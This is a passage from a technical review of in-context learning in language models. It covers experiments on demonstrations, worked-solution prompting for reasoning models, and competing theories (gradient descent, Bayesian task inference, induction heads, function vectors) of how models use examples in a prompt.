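One of the variations suggests that the models did learn from the examples. When De Wynter replaced the words of the instruction with random ones, accuracy fell sharply if there were few examples, but with more examples it came close to that of the normal prompts. The examples must therefore have supplied much of the information missing from the instruction.

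In another variation, however, GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had the negative label, even though such examples never show a positive case. The models also lost accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, which differed systematically from the examples, and they lost the most with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps. A model that had learned the underlying rule would not depend so much on the kind of example it had seen.

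De Wynter also reports that simple methods, such as copying the label of the most similar known case, beat the models' average on half the tasks. But those methods used 2,000 training items, while the models were given at most 100, so the comparison is weak evidence about learning from a few examples.

### New knowledge in recent models

Newer benchmarks give the model long contexts full of new information. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 such contexts, including the laws of a fictional country and the manual for an invented drone system. Ten leading models, all from 2025, solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the contexts, the solve rate was under 1%, so the models were using the new information.

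The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would still solve only about 17% of tasks (0.9 to the power of 16.6). Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can get most details right and still score low. A format mistake can also fail a task, and 33% to 46% of failures included one, depending on the model.

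The models did worst when they had to work out a law from data or reason inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of these tasks on average. This category comes closest to learning from demonstrations, but it makes up only about a tenth of CL-bench. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 17,502 of the marking criteria to their source and found that 71.6% were explicitly stated in the task or context, while only 2.0% came from implicit examples. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model can follow new written rules, and it cannot show how well a model infers a rule from solved cases.

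*CLBench-V* (2026) extends the idea to images, charts and maps. It has separate levels for finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge, so researchers can trace a low score to one of these steps.

The colour-scrambling test in the previous section is the most direct recent evidence about demonstrations. In that test, one example helped a video model more than a full written description of the rule. That improvement is hard to explain by either recall or recognition of a named task.

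### Learning from experience, compared with people

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people at Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. The word always came from the same list of 157, so a player could improve by finding questions that divided the list well. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each played five games, reflected on them and wrote a strategy for later games.

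These strategies raised the models' scores by 4% to 6%. As a control, the researchers had the models write strategies from the rules alone, without playing. Those strategies lowered the scores by 9% to 48%, so the gain came from playing and not just from having a strategy in the prompt. But each figure is based on only 32 test games, and gains as small as 4% could be due to chance.

Eight students then played 20 games each, and all finished with a higher average score than Claude, the model that had made the best use of accumulated experience. Some improved noticeably after one game. The students could remember everything that had happened, whereas the models carried forward only written strategies, so the gap may reflect differences in memory as well as in learning.

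In a different game, two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with the strategies they had written than without them. All of these models are now old, and the experiment measures learning from a model's own attempts, which is harder than learning from correct demonstrations.

### Locating a task or learning one

Some researchers hold that demonstrations only locate an ability the model acquired in pre-training. Their main evidence is the random-label results. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang et al., 2025) finds that models tend to apply whichever function from pre-training fits the context best.

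The flipped-label results count heavily against this view. If text-davinci-002 had merely recognised familiar tasks such as sentiment analysis, its accuracy would have stayed near 90%. Wei and colleagues also found that sufficiently large models could learn to classify lists of numbers by a linear formula, using meaningless labels. Flipping the labels, or calling good reviews "foo", might only rename categories the model already has, but the linear formula doesn't match any everyday category.

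The word-position task is evidence against the opposing view, that ICL is a general way of learning. A few demonstrations make the rule "repeat the second word" obvious to a person, yet Llama 3.1 8B followed it only 40% of the time. The effects of rare tokens and out-of-distribution inputs are also evidence against that view. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) takes an intermediate position.

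On this evidence, large models can learn new mappings from a prompt, so the claim that ICL only locates known tasks is false for them. But in most of these tests the mappings were simple, and the learning was unreliable outside the range of the examples. De Wynter left out reasoning models and expects them to do better, though with some of the same weaknesses. A model may learn one task from its demonstrations and only recognise another, so the controls have to be run on the specific task being studied.

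### An invented example

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer messages into complaints and praise, and to send each message to the East or West desk. Under an office rule, East handles messages that mention both a date and a price. The company has 16 demonstrations for each job and 200 test messages, divided equally between the two answers. All the figures below are invented.

| Prompt or test | Complaint or praise | East or West |
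|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, free-form answer | 62% | 41% |
| No demonstrations, format fixed | 88% | 50% |
| Correct demonstrations | 91% | 78% |
| Random labels | 89% | 52% |
| Flipped labels | 84% | 24% |
| Inputs without labels | 88% | 51% |
| Labels replaced by "foo" and "bar" | 83% | 77% |
| Correct demonstrations, newly written test messages | 90% | 77% |

Every row after the first uses an instruction that lists the permitted answers. The instruction never mentions the office rule.

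For complaints, the demonstrations appear to raise accuracy by 29 points, from 62% to 91%, but 26 of those points come from fixing the format. With 200 messages, the other three could easily be chance. Random and flipped labels lower accuracy only slightly, so the model is mostly relying on what it learned about complaints in training. The "foo" and "bar" row shows that it can learn from the pairs when the labels have no meaning, but it doesn't need to when the labels are ordinary. The company could drop these demonstrations and keep the instruction.

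The East and West results are very different. Fixing the format raises the model's score only to chance, and correct demonstrations add another 28 points. That gain disappears when the labels are random or missing, and when they are flipped, the model sends most messages to the wrong desk. It must therefore be using how the demonstrations pair messages with desks. Its score on newly written messages is almost the same, which rules out recall of the test set.

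The model may still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose that 44 of the 100 West messages mention a price but no date. A model that sent every message with a price to East would get those 44 wrong and the other 156 right, for an accuracy of exactly 78%. None of the controls in the table would reveal this. The company would have to check the model's answers on those 44 messages separately and, if nearly all are wrong, add a few of the messages to the demonstrations with the label "West".

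## Worked solutions as examples for multi-step reasoning

A label shows which desk should get a message, but not why. The invented company could add the reason "mentions a price but no date, so West" to its demonstration, which would rule out the rule that every message with a price goes to East. Written steps also help with the list task. The pair [3, 9, 4] → [4, 3] fits both reversing and sorting from high to low, but the steps "the largest is 9; removing it leaves 3, 4; reversed, that is 4, 3" fit only reversing.

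This method is usually called few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their school-level examples, workers plant trees in a grove, increasing the number from 15 to 21, and the solution shows the subtraction before the answer, 6. The same year, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce step-by-step answers without any examples. Few-shot prompts nevertheless became the standard way to test models on mathematics. By 2025, several groups had found that such prompts no longer helped strong models and could seriously hurt the performance of models trained to reason at length.

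### How much of the gain was formatting

Part of the apparent benefit of worked examples came from faulty scoring. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used scripts for GSM8K took the last number in a reply as the model's answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, as the prompt asked, and the scripts could pick up a different number. In one case the box contained the correct answer, 6, but the script recorded 12. Examples that ended with "So the answer is 6" led models to end their replies the same way, so the scripts misread fewer of them.

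Cheng and colleagues then blanked out parts of the examples while still using the faulty script. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx". It fell further when they also replaced the working and kept only the closing phrase, and it returned to the zero-shot level when they replaced everything. Even the closing phrase alone helped somewhat, which suggests that the examples help by showing the answer format.

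With the script corrected for every prompt, they compared prompts with no examples to prompts with eight, chosen in seven different ways. They used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. For most strong models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion weights, the zero-shot prompt matched or beat all the few-shot ones. When examples did help, the gain was often only about 0.2%. All the prompts told the model to reason step by step, so the comparison measures what examples add to that instruction. The gain on GSM8K that Upasani and colleagues found with four examples may also be partly due to format.

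The examples did help weaker models. Llama 3.2 1B improved clearly, as did two older models with seven billion weights, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B. The newer Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples although it is much smaller than the two older models, so size alone doesn't determine whether examples help. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have already learned from many worked solutions in training.

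They also tried better examples, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. Accuracy was usually higher with these than with the traditional examples, but only sometimes higher than with no examples. They also damaged the examples by replacing half the tokens, shuffling all the words or replacing every word. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, and they concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

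Their own error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, so accuracy barely changed even though about one problem in seven switched between right and wrong. Many changes to a prompt might shift the errors like this, so the counts don't show that the model learned anything.

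### Reasoning models given expert solutions

Old examples might fail because they are cruder than the solutions a modern model writes without help. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help*, using long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. For each test question, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put up to three in the prompt, with R1's full reasoning. They ran five open reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and on GPQA Diamond.

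All five models did worse with the examples than without them. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered it by 1% to 5%, and three by 4% to 8%. An unfamiliar style cannot fully explain the drops, because two of the models had learned to reason from R1's own solutions.

Length may explain some of the damage from three examples. The solutions retrieved for AIME averaged about 6,900 tokens each, including the reasoning and the final write-up, so three would use nearly 21,000. The models were limited to about 32,000 tokens in total, which would leave only about 11,000 for their own reasoning, and hard AIME problems can need more. A single example leaves plenty of room, so the one-example result is better evidence that the content itself does harm.

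Wang and colleagues describe the process as two stages. Given a question x and demonstrations D, the model writes reasoning z and then an answer y:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

The examples D appear in both factors, so an example can distort the reasoning, the answer or both. In a quick test, the model reasoned with an example in the prompt, and the example was then removed before the model wrote its answer. The score improved but stayed below the zero-shot score, so much of the harm must happen during the reasoning.

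They identify two kinds of failure. In one, the model fails to carry over a useful strategy. For example, one AIME problem asks in how many ways eight of sixteen chairs in a row can be occupied so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The retrieved example had a stricter rule, that no two neighbours may be chosen, and solved the problem by listing every forbidden pair. The useful strategy was to turn the rule into a list of forbidden patterns, which for the chairs are runs of three. The model skipped the listing and copied the example's rule that no two people may sit next to each other. That rule allows 9 arrangements, while the actual problem allows 2,907.

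In the other kind of failure, the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies its steps. The main instance given of this is less convincing. The question concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example, which also used the digits 1 to 8, split them into two groups with sums near 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. That conclusion is correct, because the two sums total 36 and must differ by a multiple of 11, and only 18 and 18 works. Wang and colleagues count it as a copying error, but the model's actual mistake was to overlook that the last digit must be even.

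Irrelevant material in examples can lower accuracy even when the examples are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) put eight solved logic puzzles in the prompt, added distracting statements to them and shuffled their premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their scores with clean examples, so the newest large models may be less affected.

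### Turning an example into advice

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the lesson of an example and hides its solution. It uses the same model for three steps:

1. The model compares the example question with the new one and notes what they share and where they differ, without solving anything. For the chairs, it might note that both problems restrict neighbours in a row, but that the new one forbids threes and the old one pairs.
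2. It reads the example's solution alongside this comparison and writes down the methods that should carry over, such as "list the forbidden patterns first".
3. It solves the new problem using these notes. The example's solution is no longer in the prompt, although the prompt printed in the paper still includes the example's question.

A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests corrections to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one.

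On AIME, I2S raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34.0% to 48.0%, or about four more problems out of 30. o1-mini, which is a reasoning model unlike GPT-4.1, gained only 2.7 points. I2S also uses more compute on each question, so the fairest comparison is with other methods that use a similar amount. A simple one is majority voting, where the model solves the problem several times without examples and the most common answer becomes the final answer.

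| AIME 2025, % correct | One attempt | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

I2S has the model read the question three times and beats a vote over three answers by 1 to 3 points, or less than one problem. Wang and colleagues consider a vote over 32 answers roughly comparable to I2S+ in compute. That vote uses no examples and does slightly better than I2S+ on AIME, but I2S+ does better on GPQA for two of the three models. The study has no control in which a model writes itself advice without seeing an example, so some of the gain may come from planning before solving. I2S clearly avoids the harm of raw solutions, but the evidence that the examples add much is weak.

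*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) supports replacing solutions with advice. The study tested three small open models on 200 problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH. The examples were each model's own correct solutions, and retrieved examples came from similar problems that the model had failed at least once. For the advice, each model compared its own attempts at training problems and wrote short general lessons.

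| MATH500, % correct | No examples | 3 random solutions | 3 retrieved solutions | Written advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 79.8 | – | 82.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.5 | 68.1 | 26.5 | 88.3 |

Ministral's score fell by 19 points with three of its own solutions in the prompt and by 61 with three retrieved ones. With written advice, it scored about the same as with no examples, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is because the advice is shorter. Gemma's score rose with all three kinds of text, but it often failed to put its answer in the required box. When another model extracted the answers instead, the gains from written advice shrank substantially, and formatting may also explain part of the gain from examples. On AppWorld, which tests models on errands across several apps, including three successful runs in the prompt raised all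 three models' scores by 1 to 2 points, which is within the usual variation between runs.

### Base models

Examples matter most for base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. A base model continues text, and an example shows it what kind of text to write. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on the Russian company's open model, reports that reasoning scores are particularly sensitive to the quality and length of the examples. On MATH-500, examples with longer reasoning generally gave better results, although the effect varied by model.

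For harder problems, Yandex left the examples out, because they can limit how long a model reasons. The report gives scores for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, under both conditions:

| LiveCodeBench, % solved at first attempt | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI 80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 284B | 38.1 | close to 0 |

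The two columns also differ in sampling settings, so small gaps mean little. The large gaps suggest that base models now vary widely in how much they depend on an example. AliceAI can start reasoning without one, probably because its last training stage used 280 billion tokens chosen to develop reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek's base model solved almost nothing without an example.

### Evidence that reasoning models can still gain

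Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models gained from long prompts of worked solutions, but they gave no zero-shot score, so some of the gain could be recovery from harm caused by the first few examples. One of their controls suggests that the models used the reasoning in the solutions. The control kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. On geometry, this did not lower the accuracy of two Qwen3 models with 16 examples, but with 128 their accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points. This fits the scrambling tests by Cheng and colleagues, who never used more than eight examples, and shows that the effect is small.

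Who wrote the solutions also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 23.6% on geometry with 16 solutions from the dataset. It averaged 35.6% with 16 of its own, even though all of them reached wrong answers. Chung and colleagues infer that a model makes better use of reasoning close to its own. On number theory, though, Qwen3-8B did better with solutions by the stronger Qwen3-14B when the prompt held 16 or 32 of them, and better with its own at 64 and 128.

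Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent-Informed Reasoning*, report gains from five examples or fewer. Their method takes the ten solved problems most similar to the new question and scores each one:

score = similarity + (P_max − P) / (P_max − P_min)

P is the example's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording of the example's question is to the model, so the score favours examples that are both relevant and familiar. The method keeps the best five, adds them to the prompt one at a time, and uses the number that makes the whole prompt most predictable. It then trains a LoRA adapter on that prompt for one step before answering.

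Without the training step, the examples raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on all five tests. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.6%, but the average length of the model's reasoning also grew, from 2,269 tokens to 3,725. With the training step, accuracy on MATH500 reached 93.2% and the average length fell to 1,485 tokens.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of examples. With the training step in place, random selection cut accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 40.0% to 19.2%, and choosing by similarity alone cut it on GPQA from 36.2% to 21.0%. The GPQA figures may be unreliable, however, because the 7B distilled model scored 22.8% without examples, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Wang, Liang and colleagues measured 51.3% for the same model. The newer study probably had a problem with the format or the length limit, and its large gains on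 GPQA may mostly come from correcting that problem.

Another favourable result has a similar weakness. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), worked examples raised a distilled 32B model's score on a mathematics test from 10% to 43.3%, while the number of times it stopped to reconsider fell from 414 per problem to fewer than three. A model that reconsiders 414 times is probably stuck in a loop, and other prompts can also get it out. On the harder tests, a plain instruction to think step by step reduced the reconsidering more than the examples did.

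Examples can also signal that a familiar problem has changed. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) slightly altered well-known school problems, and models tended to recite the solution to the original. Adding other altered problems with solutions to the prompt raised accuracy, and five examples helped more than one. The models still scored over 30% lower than on the original problems.

### What developers advise

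DeepSeek warned in its R1 paper that few-shot prompts might lower the model's performance, and tested it without them. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues in August 2025, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommended avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. That term can mean either a worked example or just an instruction to think step by step, so OpenAI's recommendation is less specific than DeepSeek's warning. In 2026, Yandex uses examples on standard tests of base models but omits them on the hardest tests.

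### When to include a worked solution

With an instruction-tuned or reasoning model, the best starting point is a clear instruction that specifies the answer format, with no examples. Worked solutions are worth trying if the model is a base model, is old or very small, or if the task depends on a convention the model could not have learned in training, such as a company's rule about dates and prices. For ordinary mathematics or science questions, a strong model has already learned the methods, and a solution to a similar problem is more likely to lead it to a wrong answer than to add anything useful.

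Running the same held-out problems with and without the examples shows how many answers the examples fix and how many they break. If they fix two and break ten, the harm is probably real, because a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the examples made no difference. Three broken and one fixed would be too few changes to show harm.

Harm from the examples is often visible in the replies before it is clear in the score. The model may state a condition that belongs to an example or use numbers that don't occur in the new problem. Its reasoning may become much shorter than it was without examples, or stop early because the prompt has left too little room for it. If accuracy keeps falling as examples are added, choosing better ones is unlikely to be enough. The user can replace the solutions with a line or two of general advice, or remove them and use the tokens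 for several independent attempts.

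## Whether reading examples amounts to training on them

Correct worked solutions in a prompt can make a strong model less accurate, which would be strange if reading examples were a form of training on them. Yet several groups of researchers have proposed that a transformer reading demonstrations performs gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but within a single pass and without changing its stored weights. If they are right, someone with a handful of examples could expect much the same result from prompting as from fine-tuning, and could choose whichever takes fewer resources.

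### One gradient step written as attention

The simplest case is fitting a linear formula. Each input x is a short list of numbers, the prediction is w · x (multiply matching entries and add the results), and training has to find the weights w. The squared error over the demonstrations is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. A gradient step subtracts this from w after multiplying it by a learning rate η. Starting from w = 0, the term w · xᵢ vanishes and the step gives w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q is then

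w · x_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

Attention computes nearly the same sum, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. Linear attention is a simplified version that leaves out the softmax, which turns match scores into weights that add up to 1. If the xᵢ are the keys, the yᵢ are the values and x_q is the query, linear attention computes the sum above, apart from the constant η.

Suppose the demonstrations are x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = −1, the query is x_q = (3, 1), and η = 1. One training step gives w = (2, −1), which predicts 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5. Attention produces the same prediction without computing w, by multiplying each label by its example's match score with the query (3 and 1) and adding the results: 2 · 3 + (−1) · 1 = 5.

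Putting the softmax back makes attention a weighted average of the values. With these keys and values, its output must lie between −1 and 2, and is about 1.4. Later parts of the network can rescale that number, but the calculation is no longer a gradient step.

The example is also unusually easy, because a single step fits both demonstrations exactly. If the second demonstration were x₂ = (1, 1) with y₂ = 1, the correct weights would still be (2, −1), but one step from zero would give (3, 1) and predict 10 instead of 5. Training would need more steps and a smaller learning rate, and a transformer imitating this training would need more layers.

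### What the two 2022 papers prove

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version of this result. If each token holds an input together with its output, there are key, query and value matrices with which one layer of linear attention changes the predictions exactly as one gradient step on the squared error would. The proof shows that such matrices exist, not that training finds them.

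To see whether it does, they trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. The trained layer predicted almost exactly what one gradient step would, and its matrices matched the ones in the proof after correcting for rescalings that cancel out. Models with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent because they also adjusted for the error rising more steeply in some directions than in others. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain the single-layer result by proving that one layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step.

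Real prompts put an input and its output in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers first merge the two in their early layers and then learn from the merged tokens. Even so, they expect their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a standard transformer, including its softmax, needs only a fixed number of layers to compute the prediction that follows from one gradient step on one example. A wider transformer can make a stronger update, adding one more example to a ridge regression (a least-squares fit that penalises large weights).

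Their 16-layer transformer, trained on linear problems without noise, made predictions very close to those of ordinary least squares, which solves for the best-fitting weights directly. One gradient step, or one pass through the examples one at a time, matched its predictions much less well. In the harder example above, this is the difference between answering 5 and answering 10. The best-matching algorithm also changed with the model's depth and the noise in the data. So even on linear regression, "gradient descent" is too narrow a description of what transformers learn to do.

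Both papers trained transformers on nothing but regression problems laid out as demonstrations. Neither proves anything about a model that learned from ordinary text.

### A prompt as a change of weights

A later result drops most of these restrictions. Each transformer layer passes the output of attention through a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a layer produces the same output with demonstrations in the prompt as it would without them if the weights of this network were changed in a particular way.

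Suppose attention outputs a single number, 2 without the demonstrations and 3 with them, and the network multiplies it by a weight of 4. The demonstrations raise the product from 8 to 12. Without the demonstrations, raising the weight from 4 to 6 would also give 12.

For real layers, let A(x) be the attention output at the query token x without the demonstrations, A(C, x) the output with demonstrations C in the prompt, and W the network's first weight matrix. The smallest change to W that makes up for removing the demonstrations is

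ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W [A(C, x) − A(x)], which is exactly what was lost by removing the context C. ΔW has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Most transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, and for these the equivalent change includes a vector as well as the matrix.

Unlike an adapter, ΔW depends on the query. If the demonstrations lower the attention output for another query from 2 to 1, the product falls to 4. Reproducing that product without the demonstrations takes a weight of 2, but the first query needed a weight of 6, so no fixed weight works for both. Dherin and colleagues also conclude that, for transformers in general, a single weight change can only approximate the effect of a prompt.

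The theorem requires only that A(x) is not zero, so it holds for softmax attention, recurrent networks, prompts without examples and untrained models. That generality weakens it as an account of learning, because a page of nonsense fed to a transformer with random weights "changes the weights" in the same sense. Dherin and colleagues also write the token-by-token changes as gradient steps, but they point out that any running sum can be written this way.

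The evidence that the changes amount to useful learning therefore comes from experiments, none of which used a language model. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied changes reduced the error about as quickly as fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in a similar direction. In a one-layer model, a single fixed change fitted to a sample of up to 100 queries came close to the accuracy of the full prompt on new queries when the sample was large enough.

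### Testing the claim on a language model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers have conflated two claims. The 2022 proofs establish that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, but it does not follow that ordinary pre-training produces such weights. The matrices in the proof by von Oswald and colleagues are very unlike those of a real model. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, Meta's open model from 2023, the proof would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and far fewer actually are.

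Shen and colleagues also use the order of examples to argue that reading them differs from training on them. A gradient step on a batch adds up one term per example, so their order doesn't matter, but language models do respond to the order of examples in a prompt. Training on one example at a time is also sensitive to order, so Shen and colleagues measured that too. On AGNews, a news-classification task, they put eight examples in ten different orders. LLaMA-7B's predictions varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model trained on them one at a time.

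In their main experiment, they gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the model's ten most probable tokens. These overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. This was still true when they fine-tuned only the parts of the model that the theory points to. Prompting was also more accurate in most cases. Fine-tuning reached comparable accuracy only with 512 examples, scoring 69% on AGNews, up from 42% with eight.

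This is good evidence that prompting a language model is not the same as fine-tuning it, but a weaker version of the claim could still be true. The fine-tuning went through the same few examples 200 times, whereas a forward pass could imitate only a few steps. Most pairs of fine-tuned models also had little overlap with each other, so low overlap with prompting does not by itself rule out some other form of gradient descent. Part of the accuracy gap may also come from answer format. With eight examples, fine-tuning scored 36% on RTE, which has two possible answers, and a score that far below chance suggests that the model often gave neither. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every part of the model where the hidden learning might happen.

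The theorem by Dherin and colleagues comes closest to answering these objections. It needs no special weights, which answers the complaint about unrealistic assumptions, and because the equivalence is exact, the implied weight change is as sensitive to example order as the model itself. But the theorem does not show that this change reduces error on the demonstrations in a real language model, which it would have to do to count as training. In May 2026, the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still described the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as a debated hypothesis.

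Similar behaviour is weak evidence that reading examples amounts to training on them. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that ICL behaves like classifiers trained by gradient descent on the same examples, but also like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar examples without any training. Both can be true because one gradient step is itself a vote weighted by similarity. In its formula, each label yᵢ counts in proportion to xᵢ · x_q, the similarity between its input and the query.

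### Inferring the task instead of learning it

The main rival account treats demonstrations as evidence about which known task the prompt contains. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one subject and style. To predict its next word, a model has to work out what sort of document it is reading. Given a prompt, the same skill picks out the task:

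p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks in the pre-training data. In the list task, suppose that after the largest number is dropped, the rest are sorted three times as often as they are reversed in the pre-training text. The model then starts with a 75% probability on sorting. The two original demonstrations fit both rules and leave this probability unchanged. The third, [9, 5, 1] → [1, 5], might have a probability of 90% under reversing and 1% under sorting, allowing for errors. It would then multiply the odds of reversing by 90, from 1:3 to 30:1, which is a probability of about 97%. The model's weights do not change, and it learns no new rule.

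A prompt made of examples differs from ordinary text in how one sentence follows another. In a biography, "Albert Einstein was German" leads on to his work, not to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the right task if each example gives more evidence about the task than these unnatural transitions obscure. The proof assumes that the text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random generators with hidden states), that the model has learned this mixture perfectly, and that the mixture includes the prompt's task. It covers only the limit of infinitely many examples.

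Wies and colleagues extended the guarantee to a finite number of examples and to imperfect pre-training. They assume that every task makes up some minimum share of the pre-training text, that the tasks differ enough from one another, and that consecutive examples are nearly independent. Under these assumptions, the probability of each wrong task relative to the right one shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. The guarantee holds even when the labels in the prompt are random, because the model can identify the task from the inputs alone. This is consistent with the early experiments in which random labels did little harm.

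Both theories cover only tasks that occur in pre-training. When Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on text from five artificial sources and then prompted them with text from five new ones, ICL failed. Wies and colleagues leave new tasks as an open question. Larger language models can follow flipped labels and formulas that match no familiar category, so the theories, read strictly, are wrong for them. One could defend the theories by counting "do whatever the examples do" as a task that models meet in pre-training, but they would then fit almost any result and no longer predict when prompting fails.

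If the examples are independent, a Bayesian learner should draw the same conclusion from them in any order, but reordering four examples changed the small transformers' accuracy by 10% to 40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence from 2024 that language models also violate the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions do not drift, on average, as it generates more data for itself. A Bayesian learner has this property whenever order carries no information.

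### Circuits found inside models

Other researchers look for the parts of a trained model that carry out ICL. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run the attention calculation side by side with different weights. The best-known circuit is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposes as a main source of ICL. It uses heads in two layers. The earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the later head finds places where that mark matches the current token and copies the token there. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, the circuit predicts "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

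A head that only copied exactly would not solve the list task. After the answer's opening bracket, it would predict a number that had followed an earlier opening bracket (3, 4, 7, 5 or 6), but the right number is 2. The circuit does suit the copying test by Niu and colleagues.

Function vectors are a better candidate for tasks that need more than copying. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) finds them in GPT-J as follows:

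1. Run the model on many few-shot prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and record the average output of every attention head.
2. Shuffle the labels in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how far this restores the right answer. Repeat this for every head.
4. Add together the average outputs of the few heads that help most. The sum is the function vector.

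Adding this function vector to the model's internal state while it processes an unrelated prompt makes it perform the task, even though the prompt contains no examples. A few attention heads can therefore encode the task shown in the demonstrations in one vector that works for different queries. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds little overlap between the heads that carry function vectors and induction heads. Switching off the function vector heads hurt performance on few-shot prompts more than switching off the induction heads did.

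A function vector might contain something like a name for a task the model already knows, or it might encode a new mapping in enough detail for the model to apply it. Finding a function vector therefore does not show whether the model recognised a task or learned one.

### How training data decides which circuit forms

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, built a setting simple enough to tell these possibilities apart. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, each defined by a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A larger K means more diverse training data.

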